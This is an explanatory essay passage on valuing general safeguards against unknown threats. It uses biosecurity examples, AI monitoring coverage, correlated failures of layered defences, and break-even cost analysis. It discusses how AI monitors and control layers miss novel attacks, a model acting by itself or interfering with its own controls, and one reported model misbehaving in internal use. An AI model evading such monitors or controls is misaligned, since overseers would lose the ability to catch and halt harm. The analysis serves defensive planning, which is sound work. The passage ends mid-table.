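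This takes a lot of sequencing, because a new virus would at first be a tiny part of the sample. If it accounts for one fragment in a billion, a laboratory that reads 100 million fragments a week has about a 10% chance of detecting it that week, while one that reads 10 billion would detect it about ten times. If infections double every five days, the smaller laboratory would reach ten detections a week about 33 days later, so reading a hundred times as much material gains about a month's warning. Each further doubling of the sequencing gains only five days.

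A firm price for a national network of this kind is hard to find. The American Society for Microbiology wants Congress to authorise $120m a year for the existing US wastewater system, which helped officials follow H5N1 bird flu in 2025 when clinics were detecting few cases. That system mostly tests for particular germs. Sequencing everything at the same sites would cost more, so $120m is closer to a minimum than an estimate. It is still less than a quarter of what BioShield committed to a single anthrax treatment, though the network would need the money every year.

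Protective equipment works without detection. A respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters the air, catches particles whatever virus they carry, but it protects only people who have one. The US national stockpile sent out about 85 million respirators in the 2009 flu pandemic, and the government never replaced most of them. In March 2020 health officials told Congress that the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators the country might need in a severe pandemic. Nurses wore the same disposable masks for days, and hospitals bid against one another for new ones.

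Cleaner indoor air is harder to run down in this way, because people use it every day. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or disable airborne germs before anyone breathes them in. In the early 1940s William and Mildred Wells put ultraviolet lamps in some classrooms in and around Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic, far fewer children caught the disease in those classrooms than in ones without lamps. Later school trials were disappointing, probably in part because children also caught measles on buses and at home.

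The lamps may have worked just as well in the later trials, but they protected people only in the classroom. General defences like these are hard to test. A researcher can measure how many germs a lamp kills, but the number of infections it prevents depends on where else people meet. Nobody can run a trial against Disease X either, so the best available tests are drills, earlier outbreaks and diseases that seem similar.

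General defences are also usually weaker against any one threat. An anthrax drug, for example, is much more useful to a doctor treating an anthrax patient than an air filter. A government that can name a serious danger should often buy the specific treatment and keep general defences for dangers it has missed. BARDA, the US agency that manages BioShield, seems to accept this. According to *A Framework for Assessing Viral Pathogens* (2025), its strategy combines assessing particular viruses with building flexible ways to respond to new ones.

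### Paying in the quiet years

The mask shortage is an example of what the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) calls the "on-again/off-again" rhythm of American biodefence. Congress spends heavily after a disaster and loses interest when nothing follows. Even BioShield, which began with $5.6bn for ten years, lost about 40% of that money, although much of what it lost went to earlier-stage research on similar products. The Congressional Research Service points out that lawmakers could take the absence of attacks since 2001 as a reason to stop funding the programme. They could not easily tell whether it had been useless or they had been lucky.

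The same thing happened after COVID-19. Many provisions of the main US preparedness law expired in September 2023, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) describes a series of short extensions. In February 2026, GHTC (2026), a coalition that promotes global health research, was still asking for a full renewal. Axios (2024) reported that Congress had taken back $4.3bn of COVID-19 funding, which might reduce genomic sequencing, but had raised BARDA's budget in the same package.

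In June 2025 the Trump administration idled the White House's pandemic office, which had opened only two years before. That August the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled nearly $500m of research on mRNA vaccines. Madad's *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* calls the cancellation a dangerous reversal. Kennedy argued that the vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections and that the money should go to broader technologies. But mRNA is attractive for responding to an unknown disease because developers can insert a new virus's genetic sequence and keep most of the manufacturing process the same.

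CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* reports that early in 2026, staff at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases were told to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website. About a third of the institute's $6.6bn budget was going to emerging diseases and related threats, and its leaders wanted to concentrate on infections that Americans already have. This is a serious argument, since those infections kill people every year, and it is the most common reason for rejecting a general defence.

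By July the federal health agencies were asking for $53.5bn over three years, compared with $20bn if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. BARDA's budget would rise from $1.8bn in 2026 to $13.7bn in 2027. These figures are the agencies' professional judgement of what they need, and Congress may give them much less.

International funding is smaller. In September 2026 Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged $240m towards CEPI's plan for 2027–2031, according to CEPI (2026). That is about half of what Kennedy had cancelled for mRNA research. CEPI still funds adaptable vaccine technology. CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reported that in June CEPI offered up to $9.7m to a company whose method might one day help against Disease X.

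Some advocates hope that classing pandemic preparedness as national security will protect its funding. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that officials and drug company executives want governments to do this. The executives would be selling some of the products, and the national security label did not save BioShield's original fund.

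### What makes a general defence worth having

The better general defences act on a step that many different attacks require. An airborne virus has to travel through air to reach the lungs, so an air filter works even against viruses that no one has discovered. An anthrax drug acts much later and against only one disease. A general defence must also be put in the right place, as the school trials showed.

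It also helps if people use the defence in ordinary years. Cleaner air means fewer colds and less smoke, and a sewage-monitoring network can track flu. These benefits offset part of the cost even if Disease X never comes, and regular use keeps the equipment working and gives someone a reason to defend the budget. Nobody used the stockpiled respirators day to day, so hardly anyone noticed that most of them were gone.

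A defence that can expand quickly costs less to hold in reserve. A government does not need to vaccinate everyone against every possible virus if it can adapt a prototype vaccine and manufacture it in time. But trials, factories and clinics all have to expand too. In the Bundibugyo response, volunteers received vaccines within weeks, but months later the response was still far from protecting most people at risk.

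| Defence | What it acts on | Use in an ordinary year | How fast it can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax drug | One disease | Almost none | Slowly |
| Prototype vaccine | Viruses in one family | Some, against known relatives | Weeks to first trials, much longer to mass supply |
| Sequencing of sewage | Any germ that leaves enough traces there | Tracks known diseases | Quickly, once sites and laboratories exist |
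| Stored respirators | Germs that people breathe in | Little, unless hospitals rotate the stock | At once, until the stock runs out |
| Cleaner indoor air | Germs in shared air | High | Slowly, building by building |

The monitoring in the invented example does fairly well by these standards. Anyone who attacks through the developer's service has to send requests to the model, and a model acting by itself has to take actions that the developer could record. The same monitoring would also catch ordinary fraud and faults. The developer could quickly extend the software to cover more activity, but hiring staff to investigate alarms would take longer. The monitoring would not cover a thief who copied the model and ran it elsewhere, just as the defence against measles did not cover the bus where the children were infected.

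Biosecurity is a less reliable guide to AI in other respects. A natural virus evolves, but it does not study the defences and plan a way round them, as a hacker or a capable AI model might. A filter that catches 95% of particles today will catch about the same share of a new virus next year, but the monitoring of AI systems may become less effective. Biosecurity applies most directly to AI-assisted biological attacks, because masks and clean air work whoever designed the germ. Several developers' capability thresholds cover such attacks.

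Software also changes much faster than biology. This helps defenders in some ways, since a developer can update its monitoring in an afternoon and stage a mock attack the next day, while a vaccine trial takes months. But the developer may also release a new model several times a year, and each one could open routes to misuse that the last one did not. Virologists can count 25 families of virus that infect people and ask how many a defence would cover, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways to misuse an AI model.

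## Estimating how much of an unknown threat a safeguard would stop

The security staff in the invented example cannot measure the monitoring's coverage directly, because they cannot stage attacks that nobody has described. They can estimate it by mapping the steps that attacks have in common, testing the monitoring on attacks its designers have not seen, hiring outsiders to attack it, or studying near misses. All of these methods tend to make coverage look higher than it is.

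### Steps that many attacks share

AI attacks share some steps, just as all airborne viruses travel through air. Someone needs access to a capable model, unless the model acts by itself. The model must do the harmful work, the results must reach a target, and the damage must happen faster than victims can contain it.

An analyst can estimate a safeguard's coverage by multiplying the share of attacks that would pass through the point where it acts by the fraction of those it would catch. In the invented example, suppose that 80% of attacks would use the model on the developer's own computers and that monitoring would catch half of those in time, which gives the 40% coverage. The other 20% of attacks might involve a stolen copy or another company's model.

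The two new numbers are as invented as the 40%, but people can argue about them separately. Security staff can judge how hard the model would be to steal, and testers can count how many mock attacks the monitoring catches. The answer may still be vague. If the first number is between 60% and 90% and the second is between 30% and 70%, coverage is between 18% and 63%.

Attackers will also react to the monitoring. If a quarter of those who would have used the developer's computers switch to another model, only 60% of attacks still pass through the monitored systems, and coverage falls to 30%. The analyst may also have missed a route, just as the students failed to notice missing branches in the fault tree. She should give "some other route" its own share and count none of it as blocked without a reason.

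The main general safeguards for AI act on different steps:

| Safeguard | Step it acts on | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated training environments | A model in development reaching outside systems | Misuse after release |
| Monitoring | Harmful work on the developer's computers | Stolen copies and other companies' models |
| Security of model weights | Theft of the model | Misuse through the ordinary service |
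| Staged access | An attacker getting permission to use the model | Dangerous users who pass the checks, and a model acting by itself |
| Power to halt | The continuation of an attack | Attacks that finish before anyone notices |
| Resilience in society | The damage | Harm that is too fast or too lasting to repair |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's other safeguards. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists weight protection and encryption among the controls that OpenAI added that summer. OpenAI also trains its strongest models offline. It uses those models to look for gaps in the isolation, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

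Some safeguards depend on others. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the central system goes down. But someone has to make that decision first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of monitoring detecting worrying activity, after which staff had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. On those figures, nearly all the delay comes before the decision to intervene, so a faster shutdown would add very little coverage. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes a safety brake controlled from outside the AI system, which would help if the AI system interfered with its own controls.

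### Testing on attacks the designers have not seen

Machine-learning researchers routinely test a system on examples held out of its training. A safety team can hold out whole classes of attack in the same way. If its red team knows ten classes, it can show the designers nine and keep the tenth secret until they have finished building the monitoring. Ideally, the team then repeats the test with a different secret class and new designers. Suppose the monitoring stops 90% of attacks from the classes the designers saw and 45% from the classes they did not. The 45% is a much better estimate of how well it would stop attacks that nobody has described.

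Holding back a whole class matters because a designer who has studied ninety-nine fraudulent emails will probably do well on the hundredth. Even so, the 45% is probably too high because, as with hidden flaws, someone had already thought of the secret class. Ten classes is also a small sample. A safeguard that would fail against a quarter of new classes still has about a 6% chance of stopping all ten, and testing a thousand variants of each class would not change that. Once the designers have seen the results and fixed the faults, the next test needs a new secret class.

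A product maker's own tests can be badly misleading. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed very accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company tested new safeguards it had built after a model misbehaved during internal use. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is good evidence that the company had dealt with a known problem, but weak evidence about new ones, because the designers knew about the incidents when they built the safeguards. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests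 can anticipate everything a model might do.

Outside testers may think of attacks that the designers did not. OpenAI has worked with American and British government institutes to test its safeguards against biological misuse. In November 2026 it announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would also challenge its defences. They will use OpenAI's own models, so they may share some of the company's blind spots. Testers also tend to report only the flaws they find, which helps with repairs but does not show what share of attacks a safeguard would stop. To estimate that share, they would have to record every serious attempt, including the failures, and make sure that the attempts were really different.

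Estimates of coverage also depend on when the tests are run. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that tests just before release do nothing to catch a model misbehaving during training or internal use. An outside team that arrives in the last week may measure coverage of customer misuse well without measuring coverage of what happened in the laboratory.

Near misses are attacks or failures that came close to causing harm, for instance because one safeguard missed them and another caught them. They are especially useful as evidence because nobody had to imagine them. OpenAI reports that when its models improved on tests based on real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use. But near misses are hard to count. Companies have reasons to keep embarrassing ones quiet, so Microsoft wants governments to provide a protected way to share them. Attacks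 that get past every safeguard unnoticed are not counted, and a year without near misses may only mean that nobody attacked.

Any estimate also becomes less reliable when the developer trains a new model, because a test that gave 45% for last year's model may give a different result for this year's. OpenAI admits in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it is hard to make safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable) as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

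### The arithmetic of layers

Developers usually combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch attacks that another misses. This strategy, known as defence in depth, works less well when the safeguards fail against the same attacks.

Suppose each of two layers stops 80% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first layer misses 200. If the second layer does as well against those 200 as against any others, it stops 160 of them. The other 40 get through, or 4% of the original 1,000.

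Now suppose that half of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a kind of attack that neither design team considered. Both layers then miss the same 100 attacks. Each layer also misses 100 of the other 900 attacks for unrelated reasons, and about 11 of those will get past both layers by chance. In total, about 111 attacks get through, or 11%.

| Layers, each stopping 80% | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | Attacks that get through if half the failures share a cause |
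|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

After the second layer, adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps, because 10% of attacks will beat any number of layers with that weakness. A third layer of a different kind could be far more useful even if it stopped only half of attacks. If it also stopped half of the attacks that had beaten the first two layers, it would cut the leak from 11.1% to about 5.6%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, therefore think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

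Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven techniques for making models behave well. The conditions included a sudden jump in ability and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Three techniques that are cheap to add to current training methods, including training on human feedback, were all vulnerable to the same five conditions. The more expensive techniques had fewer weaknesses. The comparison is based on reasoning and earlier research, not new experiments, and it doesn't cover monitoring. Monitoring may well fail under different conditions from training, which would be a good reason to use both.

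But developers often use AI models to do the monitoring, and AI models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33%. More accurate models were more alike in their errors, even when different companies had made them.

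Models also make similar errors in forecasting experiments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect match. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. These numbers do not apply directly to monitors, because spotting an attack is a different task from answering a quiz or making a forecast. Still, a developer that buys a second monitor from another company should not assume that it is an independent layer.

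### Why a new attack is likely to beat several layers

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts or training data. Jo (2026) observes in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models may agree more than expected because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Similarly, an unfamiliar attack is hard for every layer to stop.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 attacks are familiar and 200 are new, and that each of two layers of safeguards misses 10% of the familiar attacks and 60% of the new ones. Each layer then misses 80 familiar attacks and 120 new ones, so it stops 80% overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, 8 familiar attacks and 72 new ones get past both. The total leak is 8%, twice the 4% obtained by multiplying the layers' overall miss rates. For new attacks alone the leak is 36%, which is the number to use for an unspecified pathway.

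There are three reasons to expect this pattern in practice. The teams that build a developer's safeguards usually work from the same threat models and past incidents, so if one team overlooks an attack, the others probably do too. They have also had a chance to fix the weaknesses they know about, so those that remain are disproportionately ones nobody noticed. Finally, an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets past every safeguard.

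The developer may not be able to see any of this in its records. When the two layers in the first calculation fail independently, 160 attacks appear only in the first layer's log, 160 only in the second's and 640 in both. A common way to estimate how many appear in neither is to multiply the first two numbers and divide by the third. This gives 40, which is correct. If half the failures share a cause, about 89 attacks appear in each log alone and 711 in both. The same calculation now gives 11, but the true number is 111. Nearly three times as many attacks get through, yet the logs make the defences look better than before, because an attack that beats both layers appears in neither log.

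### Preparing society for attacks that get through

A layer of defense outside the developer's control is less likely to share the weaknesses of the developer's own safeguards. A hospital with good backups can restore its records whichever model the attacker used, and once a company has repaired a flaw in its software, no attacker can exploit it. Such defenses also protect against attacks that use stolen copies or rival models, which the developer cannot monitor.

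In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner says she thinks governments should concentrate on this kind of resilience instead of trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner objects that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. An ability that requires a world-class computing cluster today may need only a gaming laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

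Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the wide spread of that ability an "adaptation buffer". Defenders know roughly what is coming and can use the time to repair software, help the operators of power grids and hospitals, plan for recovery, and improve disease detection. She supports some restrictions to give defenders more time, such as developers protecting their models' weights and releasing new abilities in stages. Better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do would also let defenders start earlier.

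OpenAI and Microsoft now make similar proposals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI may give defenders an advantage, and Microsoft wants governments and industry to strengthen likely targets before a new capability spreads. Both companies sell AI, so they would gain if society spent more on defences and restricted their products less. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though Toner made it without standing to gain in the same way.

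Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect very capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad portfolio of defences, of which training models to behave well is only one part. They write that resilience is the most neglected part and "must become central". They also believe that people and organisations change more slowly than AI capabilities do, which is a problem for their proposal because organisations such as hospitals and water companies would have to change. They propose reforming institutions to address this, but governments have often been reluctant to pay for resilience, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges.

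The strongest reply to the resilience argument is that some harms leave no time to adapt. A cyberattack could hit thousands of organisations before any of them installs a fix. A new virus could spread faster than factories can make a vaccine. Even in the simulation of the 100 Days Mission, with its generous assumptions, 43% of the excess deaths happened. Keeping the ability to cause such harms away from attackers for another year may save more lives than a better recovery plan.

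Toner accepts much of this. She says the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once, and she does not apply her argument to AI systems that escape human control. There may be no buffer in that case, because the first model with the dangerous ability would also be the attacker. The staff in the invented example worry about both a human attacker and the model itself. They can reasonably count on some help from the rest of society against a person who has to wait for the ability to spread. To contain their own model, they would have to rely mostly on isolation, monitoring and the power to halt it, which are the layers most likely to share the developer's mistakes.

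## Comparing cost with benefit: the break-even probability

The finance director in the invented example has no trustworthy estimate of the chance of an attack, but she can work out how likely an attack would have to be for the monitoring to pay for itself. Analysts call this break-even analysis. The break-even probability is the chance of attack at which a safeguard's expected benefit equals its cost.

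### The formula

Let p be the chance that a successful attack would happen this year without the monitoring. The expected benefit of the monitoring is p multiplied by its coverage and by the loss from a successful attack. Setting that benefit equal to the cost and solving for p gives:

break-even probability = cost / (coverage × loss)

In the invented example, the break-even probability is 2 / (0.4 × 500), or 1% a year. Over 1,000 years under the same conditions, a 1% annual chance of attack would lead to about ten attacks, and the monitoring would stop four of them. That would save $2,000bn, which is what 1,000 years of monitoring would cost.

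| Cost per year | Coverage | Loss from a successful attack | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | 40% | $500bn | 1% |
| $2bn | 10% | $500bn | 4% |
| $2bn | 40% | $5,000bn | 0.1% |
| $2bn | 100% | $500bn | 0.4% |

The last row shows that if the director is confident the chance of an attack is below 0.4%, she can reject the monitoring without estimating its coverage, because even perfect monitoring would not justify its cost. Otherwise coverage matters a good deal. The rough range of 18% to 63%, which came from multiplying two uncertain shares, puts the break-even probability anywhere between 2.2% and 0.6%.

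Someone who wants the monitoring will be tempted to overstate its coverage and the loss, and to understate the cost. Each of these errors lowers the break-even probability, and their effects multiply. If the true coverage were 20%, the true loss $250bn and the true cost $4bn, each figure would be wrong by a factor of two, but the break-even probability would be 8% instead of 1%.

The analyst also has to measure coverage against the attacks that existing defences would miss. In the earlier calculation with shared weaknesses, a second layer that stopped 80% of all attacks stopped only 44% of those that got past the first. If the developer already had the first layer, the formula should use 44%.

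### How American regulators use it

American agencies use the same method when they cannot quantify a rule's benefits. Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on regulatory analysis, recommends it when unquantified benefits or costs are likely to be important. The agency asks how small the benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost.

That advice is in the 2003 version of the circular, which is in force again. The Biden administration replaced that version in 2023, but President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required the office to reinstate it. The office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

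Security rules are an obvious use for break-even analysis. Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, observe that agencies had largely not given these rules the analysis they routinely do for transport or pollution, partly because the probabilities are so poorly understood. RAND researchers combined a break-even calculation with a model of terrorism risk to assess a rule about the documents people need to enter the United States by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere. They did so because they thought the data on benefits were too poor for an ordinary comparison.

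The Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, calculated break-even figures for four attack scenarios when it proposed a rule on large private aircraft. Reviewers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, gave that analysis four out of five for its treatment of uncertainty and zero for evidence that such rules work.

The break-even formula takes coverage, the share of attacks a rule would stop, as given. An agency that assumes its rule would stop half of all attacks will get a precise break-even figure even if the rule would stop none. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) similarly notes that none of the methods in the circular establishes that a rule will produce the expected benefits.

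### Sixteen hundred attacks a year

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) used break-even analysis to argue that the United States had spent far too much on counter-terrorism since 2001. They put the increase at $75bn a year by 2009, made up of $50bn in federal spending on homeland security, $15bn on intelligence and $10bn by state and local governments. They left out private security, airport delays and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and assumed the new spending had cut the risk by 45%, which they considered generous.

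A small attack, such as the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010, might have done $100m of damage. At that size, the new spending would pay for itself only if terrorists would otherwise have carried out 1,667 successful attacks a year, or more than four a day.

This figure is probably too high, because it measures the effect of the new spending from the wrong starting point. Mueller and Stewart define the attack rate as the rate without the new spending but with the older defences in place. They also assume that older defences and public vigilance had already removed half of the original risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percentage points. By their definition, the new spending therefore stops 45 of every 50 remaining attacks, or 90%. Using 90% instead of 45% halves the break-even rate to about 833 attacks a year.

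Dividing the cost by the loss avoids the problem, because it gives the number of attacks that the spending must stop. For the smallest attacks, that number is 750 a year, whichever starting point the analyst uses. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) gives figures that match this simpler count, such as 15 attacks a year like the London bombings of 2005.

| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Mueller and Stewart's break-even rate | Attacks the spending would have to stop |
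|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | Times Square bomb, had it worked | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $5bn | London bombings, 2005 | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200bn | 11 September 2001 | About 1 a year | 1 every 2.7 years |
| $5,000bn | Nuclear explosion in Manhattan | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 67 years |

A defender of the spending could object that attacks were rare because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart reply that deaths from terrorism in the United States would have to rise thirty-five-fold, to more than 3,000 a year, before the risk approached the level that regulators usually call unacceptable. Even if every plot exposed since 2001 had succeeded, they say, the toll would have been much lower. This is a good answer for the plots that police discovered, but it doesn't cover those that people abandoned or never started because the security looked too tight.

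Another objection is that the table considers only one size of attack at a time, whereas the same spending protects against all of them. Suppose that without the spending there would be one London-sized attack a year, one attack like that of 11 September every ten years and one nuclear explosion every 200 years. The expected losses would be $5bn, $20bn and $25bn a year, or $50bn in total. Preventing 90% of those losses would be worth $45bn a year, well short of $75bn. Adding the sizes together strengthens the case for the spending, but it still takes fairly alarming assumptions to justify it.

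Mueller and Stewart concede that the spending could be justified if a nuclear attack were likely enough, but argue that the government should then spend the money specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism. That reply is sensible for terrorism, but a developer facing an unspecified pathway can't use it, because nobody can say which attack to concentrate on.

They also put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks terrorists will suddenly become much more destructive than their record suggests. AI developers are better placed to meet that burden, since they can sometimes point to a specific change, such as a model with an ability that no attacker had a year ago. They would still have to show that the ability makes a large loss likely enough to matter.

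### What belongs in the cost

A budget for software and staff leaves out much of what a safeguard costs. For AI systems, the easiest part to measure is the extra computing. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that the expanded monitoring it introduced after a security incident that summer used roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored. At that rate, monitoring $10bn worth of computing a year would cost the hypothetical $2bn.

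The 20% figure varies a lot between kinds of work. It applies only to the activity that OpenAI monitors, and a spokesperson described it as a cost of internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It therefore doesn't imply a 20% surcharge on everything a customer does with a chatbot.

The cost of a safeguard can fall quickly once engineers work on it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons such as pathogens and nerve agents, added 23.7% to the cost of running a model. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of about 1% for the version that followed a year later.

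Most of the saving came from running a lightweight check first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. The model has already done most of the computation the detector needs, so the detector adds almost none. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier to check again.

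If the hypothetical monitoring became cheaper by the same proportion, it would cost about $84m a year, and the break-even probability would fall from 1% to 0.04%. But a developer shouldn't count on this saving. OpenAI's monitoring already starts with cheap detectors of this kind and still costs 20%, probably because its later stages check long sequences of actions for many sorts of misbehaviour. Anthropic's classifiers are a narrower safeguard than the hypothetical monitoring because they detect a few known dangers.

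#### Refusals and delays

Safeguards also get in the way of people who mean no harm. Anthropic's first classifiers made its model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, and the company reports 0.05% for the new version. The 0.38% figure is imprecise because it is based on only about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073% for a version of the older design, so most of the improvement may not be due to the new design.

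A company that handled a billion requests a day would refuse 500,000 of them daily at a refusal rate of 0.05%, and 3.8 million at 0.38%. If the invented monitoring refused requests at these rates and each refusal wasted a dollar's worth of somebody's time, the yearly cost would be about $180m or $1.4bn, which would raise the break-even probability to 1.1% or 1.7%. A dollar is much too low an estimate for a biologist whose work a safeguard keeps blocking.

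Delay can cost more than computing or refusals, though its cost is harder to estimate. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and put its largest planned run on hold. When the company moved its Astra models to more secure systems that August, the computing assigned to them fell by 59.2% in a week, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

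Since some of the machines went to other work, their full price would overstate the cost of the delay. An analyst should count the value of the delayed work minus the value of the work that replaced it, and add what customers lost by waiting. If a model that saves its users $100m a week arrives two weeks late, they lose $200m, which does not appear in the developer's accounts.

#### Security and side effects

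Stronger protection for model weights has similar hidden costs. A developer may have to buy separate machines, limit how many staff can access the model and make researchers wait for permission to run experiments. OpenAI says that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no dollar figure. A company would spend some of this money anyway to keep its weights from competitors, so only the spending beyond that belongs in the calculation.

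A precaution can also create new dangers. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport security led to 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because some travellers chose to drive rather than face delays. They valued those deaths at $3.2bn a year. An AI developer could similarly increase danger if its refusals led people to switch to a rival model with weaker safeguards.

Savings may also offset the cost of a safeguard. If the hypothetical monitoring also prevented $500m a year of ordinary fraud, its net cost would be $1.5bn and the break-even probability would be 0.75%.

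### Deciding which side of the line the risk is on

The director now has to judge whether the chance of a successful attack is above or below 1% a year, rather than estimate it exactly. The formula can't help her with that judgement. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) raises the possibility that weighing benefits without numbers is basically a value judgement, which the president and his appointees have to make. But much of the director's question is about facts, and she can find evidence on those.

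It helps to ask separately whether a workable pathway exists and whether someone would use it. In the earlier case, a failed search left a 5.3% chance that a pathway exists. For the yearly chance of attack to reach 1%, the chance that someone would use the pathway this year if it existed would have to be 19%.

People with different starting points face very different questions:

| Chance that a pathway exists after a failed search | Chance of use this year needed to reach 1% |
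|---|---|
| 1.1% | 91% |
| 5.3% | 19% |
| 33% | 3% |
| 82% | 1.2% |

Someone whose view matches the first row should reject the monitoring unless attackers are almost certain to find any pathway that exists. Someone whose view matches the last row should approve it unless attackers are very rare or very unlikely to succeed. The staff and the director can now argue about how many capable attackers there are and how good the search was, which is more productive than arguing about whether 1% sounds high.

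She should ask for these estimates before anyone tells the staff the break-even probability, since people who know the target can easily adjust their estimates to meet it. She should also ask for a range, from more than one source if possible. Insurance prices can help where they exist. Mueller and Stewart report that in 2009 it typically cost $9,541 a year to insure a $303m property against terrorism, which implies a chance of attack below 1 in 30,000. The government had agreed to reinsure part of the insurers' losses, so the price probably understates the risk, but the insurers still risked their own money on the rest.

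The director can approve the monitoring without settling on a number if the staff's range runs from 3% to 10%, and reject it if the range runs from 0.01% to 0.1%. Mueller and Stewart's argument is so strong for small attacks for the same reason. Their break-even rate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the answer, and correcting their starting point changes the rate by a factor of two.

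It is worse to approve the money just because a 1% chance per year seems plausible. Most people would also call 0.1% plausible, and if the monitoring's coverage turned out to be only 10%, they would probably call 4% plausible too. Accepting every figure as plausible gives no reason to think the true chance is above any of them.

Opponents of the monitoring would be making an equally bad argument if they argued that five years without an attack show the risk must be below 1% a year. If the true chance were 10% a year, there would still be a 59% chance of five such years in a row. It would take about 300 years without an attack, under unchanged conditions, to give good evidence that the chance was below 1%.

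Some organisations do the analysis after they have made the decision. The TSA had already chosen to put full-body scanners in airports when a court told it to ask the public for comments. According to Mueller and Stewart, the scanners would cost $1.2bn a year. The Mercatus Center complained that the agency's analysis read "like an attempt to justify the prior decision" and left out any estimate of how much the scanners reduced the chance of a successful attack. An agency that has already decided can always make the break-even probability look tiny by choosing a scenario with a large enough loss.

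The director can guard against this by settling on figures for the loss and coverage before she sees the result, and by asking what evidence would make the staff withdraw their proposal. Even then, an honest estimate of the attack's probability might range from 0.3% to 3%. The break-even probability falls in the middle of that range, and she may be unable to narrow it before she has to decide.

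## Choosing a decision rule when no probability can be trusted

Decision theorists have proposed many rules for people like the finance director, who cannot tell whether the risk is above or below the break-even probability. These rules need either no probabilities or only a range. Applied to the same invented numbers, they lead to different decisions about whether to buy the monitoring.

In any year there may be no attack, an attack that the monitoring would stop, or one that it would miss. The table shows the combined loss to the developer and society in each case, in billions of dollars.

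| | No attack | Attack the monitoring would stop | Attack it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
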